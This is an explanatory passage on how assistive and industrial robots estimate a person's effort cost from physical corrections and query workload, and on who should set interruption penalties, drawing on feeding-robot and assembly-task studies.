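A robot can't learn a person's effort weight, λ, from their pushes alone. The size of a push reveals only the ratio θ/λ, where θ is how much the person cares, so a frail person who cares a lot looks the same as a strong person who cares little. To learn λ, the robot needs a second source of information about θ.

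Preference queries could provide an estimate of θ that doesn't depend on physical effort, because choosing between two videos takes no strength. Suppose a person's answers suggest that θ is 4 and they push with a size of 1. Their effort weight is then 4/(2 × 1) = 2. If their pushes have shrunk to 0.5 an hour later but their answers haven't changed, their effort weight has risen to 4, and the robot can tell that they are tired rather than satisfied. This would take extra questions, which also tire people, and no study described here has tried it.

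A short practice task is another option. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) asked 19 people to assemble a small object, which took about four minutes, and then a model aeroplane, which took about nine. Participants rated the physical and mental effort of each step. The software used the order of each person's steps in the short task to estimate how much they minded switching tools or parts and whether they preferred to do the hard steps first or last.

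With these personal weights, the software correctly predicted a person's next step on the aeroplane 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% with random weights and 54.3% by guessing among the possible steps. The gain over random weights is less than one correct prediction across the aeroplane's 17 steps. The method also estimates something narrower than λ, because everyone had to complete every step. Their choices show when they prefer to work hard, but not how much effort they would accept for a better result.

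*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) directly measured the workload of answering questions from a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. When the robot encounters an unfamiliar food, it can guess how to pick it up or ask the person. In an online study, people answered such questions while doing other tasks and rated their workload after each question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.36 for 89 people without mobility limitations. It was 0.40 for a second group, made up of 14 people with mobility limitations and three therapists simulating them.

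The researchers trained a separate model to predict each group's workload, and the robot asks for help only when the risk of a wrong guess outweighs the predicted workload. Although the groups' average workload differed by only 0.04, in simulation the robot asked for help with 87% of foods when using the first group's model and 33% when using the second's. Its average task reward, which reflects the chance of picking up the food, was 0.67 with the first model and 0.34 with the second.

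The models seem to have exaggerated the difference between the groups. The published scores imply that asking every time would lower workload by about 0.27 under the first group's model and raise it by 0.50 under the second's. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that, because they had no ratings between questions, the models' predictions over a series of questions are not always intuitive.

They then tested the robot with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis. This person reported low workload with every method, even when the robot asked every time, possibly because they often ask for help in daily life and are used to it. A weight based on the average for people with disabilities could have led the robot to ask this person fewer questions and drop more food, just to spare them effort they hardly noticed. It would be better for the robot to start from the group average and revise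 it as it learns more about the person.

Sensors might detect fatigue without anyone having to ask about it, but the same participant said that wearing extra equipment such as an EEG, which records brain activity, would add stress.

### Who should choose the number

The effort weight used to interpret a push is a fact about the person, and the robot should estimate it as accurately as it can. Deciding when to ask for feedback requires a weight that reflects a judgement about whose time and comfort matter. If the robot used one number for both, changing how often it asks would also change how it interprets pushes. Suppose a user raises λ from 1 to 4 to get fewer interruptions. By the formula θ = 2λx, the robot would then interpret a push of size 1 as a preference of strength 8 instead of 2, and so overreact to every touch.

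At home, users should probably choose the weight for interruptions themselves, by stating how many interruptions they would accept to avoid one mistake. *To Ask or Not To Ask* describes its balance between success and workload as the individual user's preference, but in the main simulation the researchers set the weights themselves, at 0.7 for success and 0.3 for workload. One unit of workload therefore counts as much as 0.43 units of success. In another test they used 0.4 for success and 0.6 for workload, so one unit of workload counts as much as 1.5 units of success.

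At work, the person who sets the weight may not be the one who helps the robot. Telrandhe and Sharma define their weights by how much an operator values robot time, wear and interruptions of "their own attention", which assumes that the operator also does the helping. If an employer sets the weight on human time at 0.5, as in the earlier wage example, the cube-moving arm asks for a reset whenever help raises its chance of success by at least 9 percentage points. A worker with a bad back might set the weight at 2, which would require a gain of at least 35 points. When the gain is between 9 and 35 points, each request benefits the employer but leaves the worker worse off.

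The wage is still useful as a minimum, since a lower weight would waste the employer's money too. Workers could then raise the weight for tasks that hurt or exhaust them. The employer would need to limit these increases, because a worker could raise the weight just to avoid the job altogether.

Developers have to set a default penalty, and their interests may differ from the user's. They might prefer a high penalty for interruptions because it makes the robot look more autonomous in a demonstration, or a low one because it brings in more corrections for training the next model. A default that varied with the user's age or disability would have the same problem as the feeding robot, which asked for help less often and performed worse with the people who most needed it to work.

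Personal estimates also raise a privacy problem. A record of someone's effort weight over several months could show that they are getting weaker, or that they are tired by three in the afternoon at work. A home robot could keep this record on the device, and a factory robot could adapt to a worker without reporting the weight to a manager.

### When a program gives the feedback

Correcting a robot takes a program no effort, so the formula for interpreting pushes no longer applies. The program can move the arm all the way to the path it scores highest, even if that path scores only slightly better. The correction then shows which path scores highest, but not by how much. Silence is also more informative for the same reason. If the program checks every motion and doesn't step in, it has found nothing to correct.

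A robot that learned from a program in the laboratory may therefore misread people in a home. It would treat a tired person's silence as approval and a frail person's small push as a request for a small change.

When a program gives the feedback, the penalty for asking should cover what the program costs to run, such as the few cents per label for a large vision-language model. In the physical test of COIL, a trained controller gave the demonstrations instead of a person, but the planner still applied a penalty of 100 for each lesson. This is a reasonable way to test a planner meant for people. COIL's total of 870, compared with 1,075 for the strongest alternative, shows how well it limits a penalty that the researchers set, and neither figure reflects any person's actual effort.
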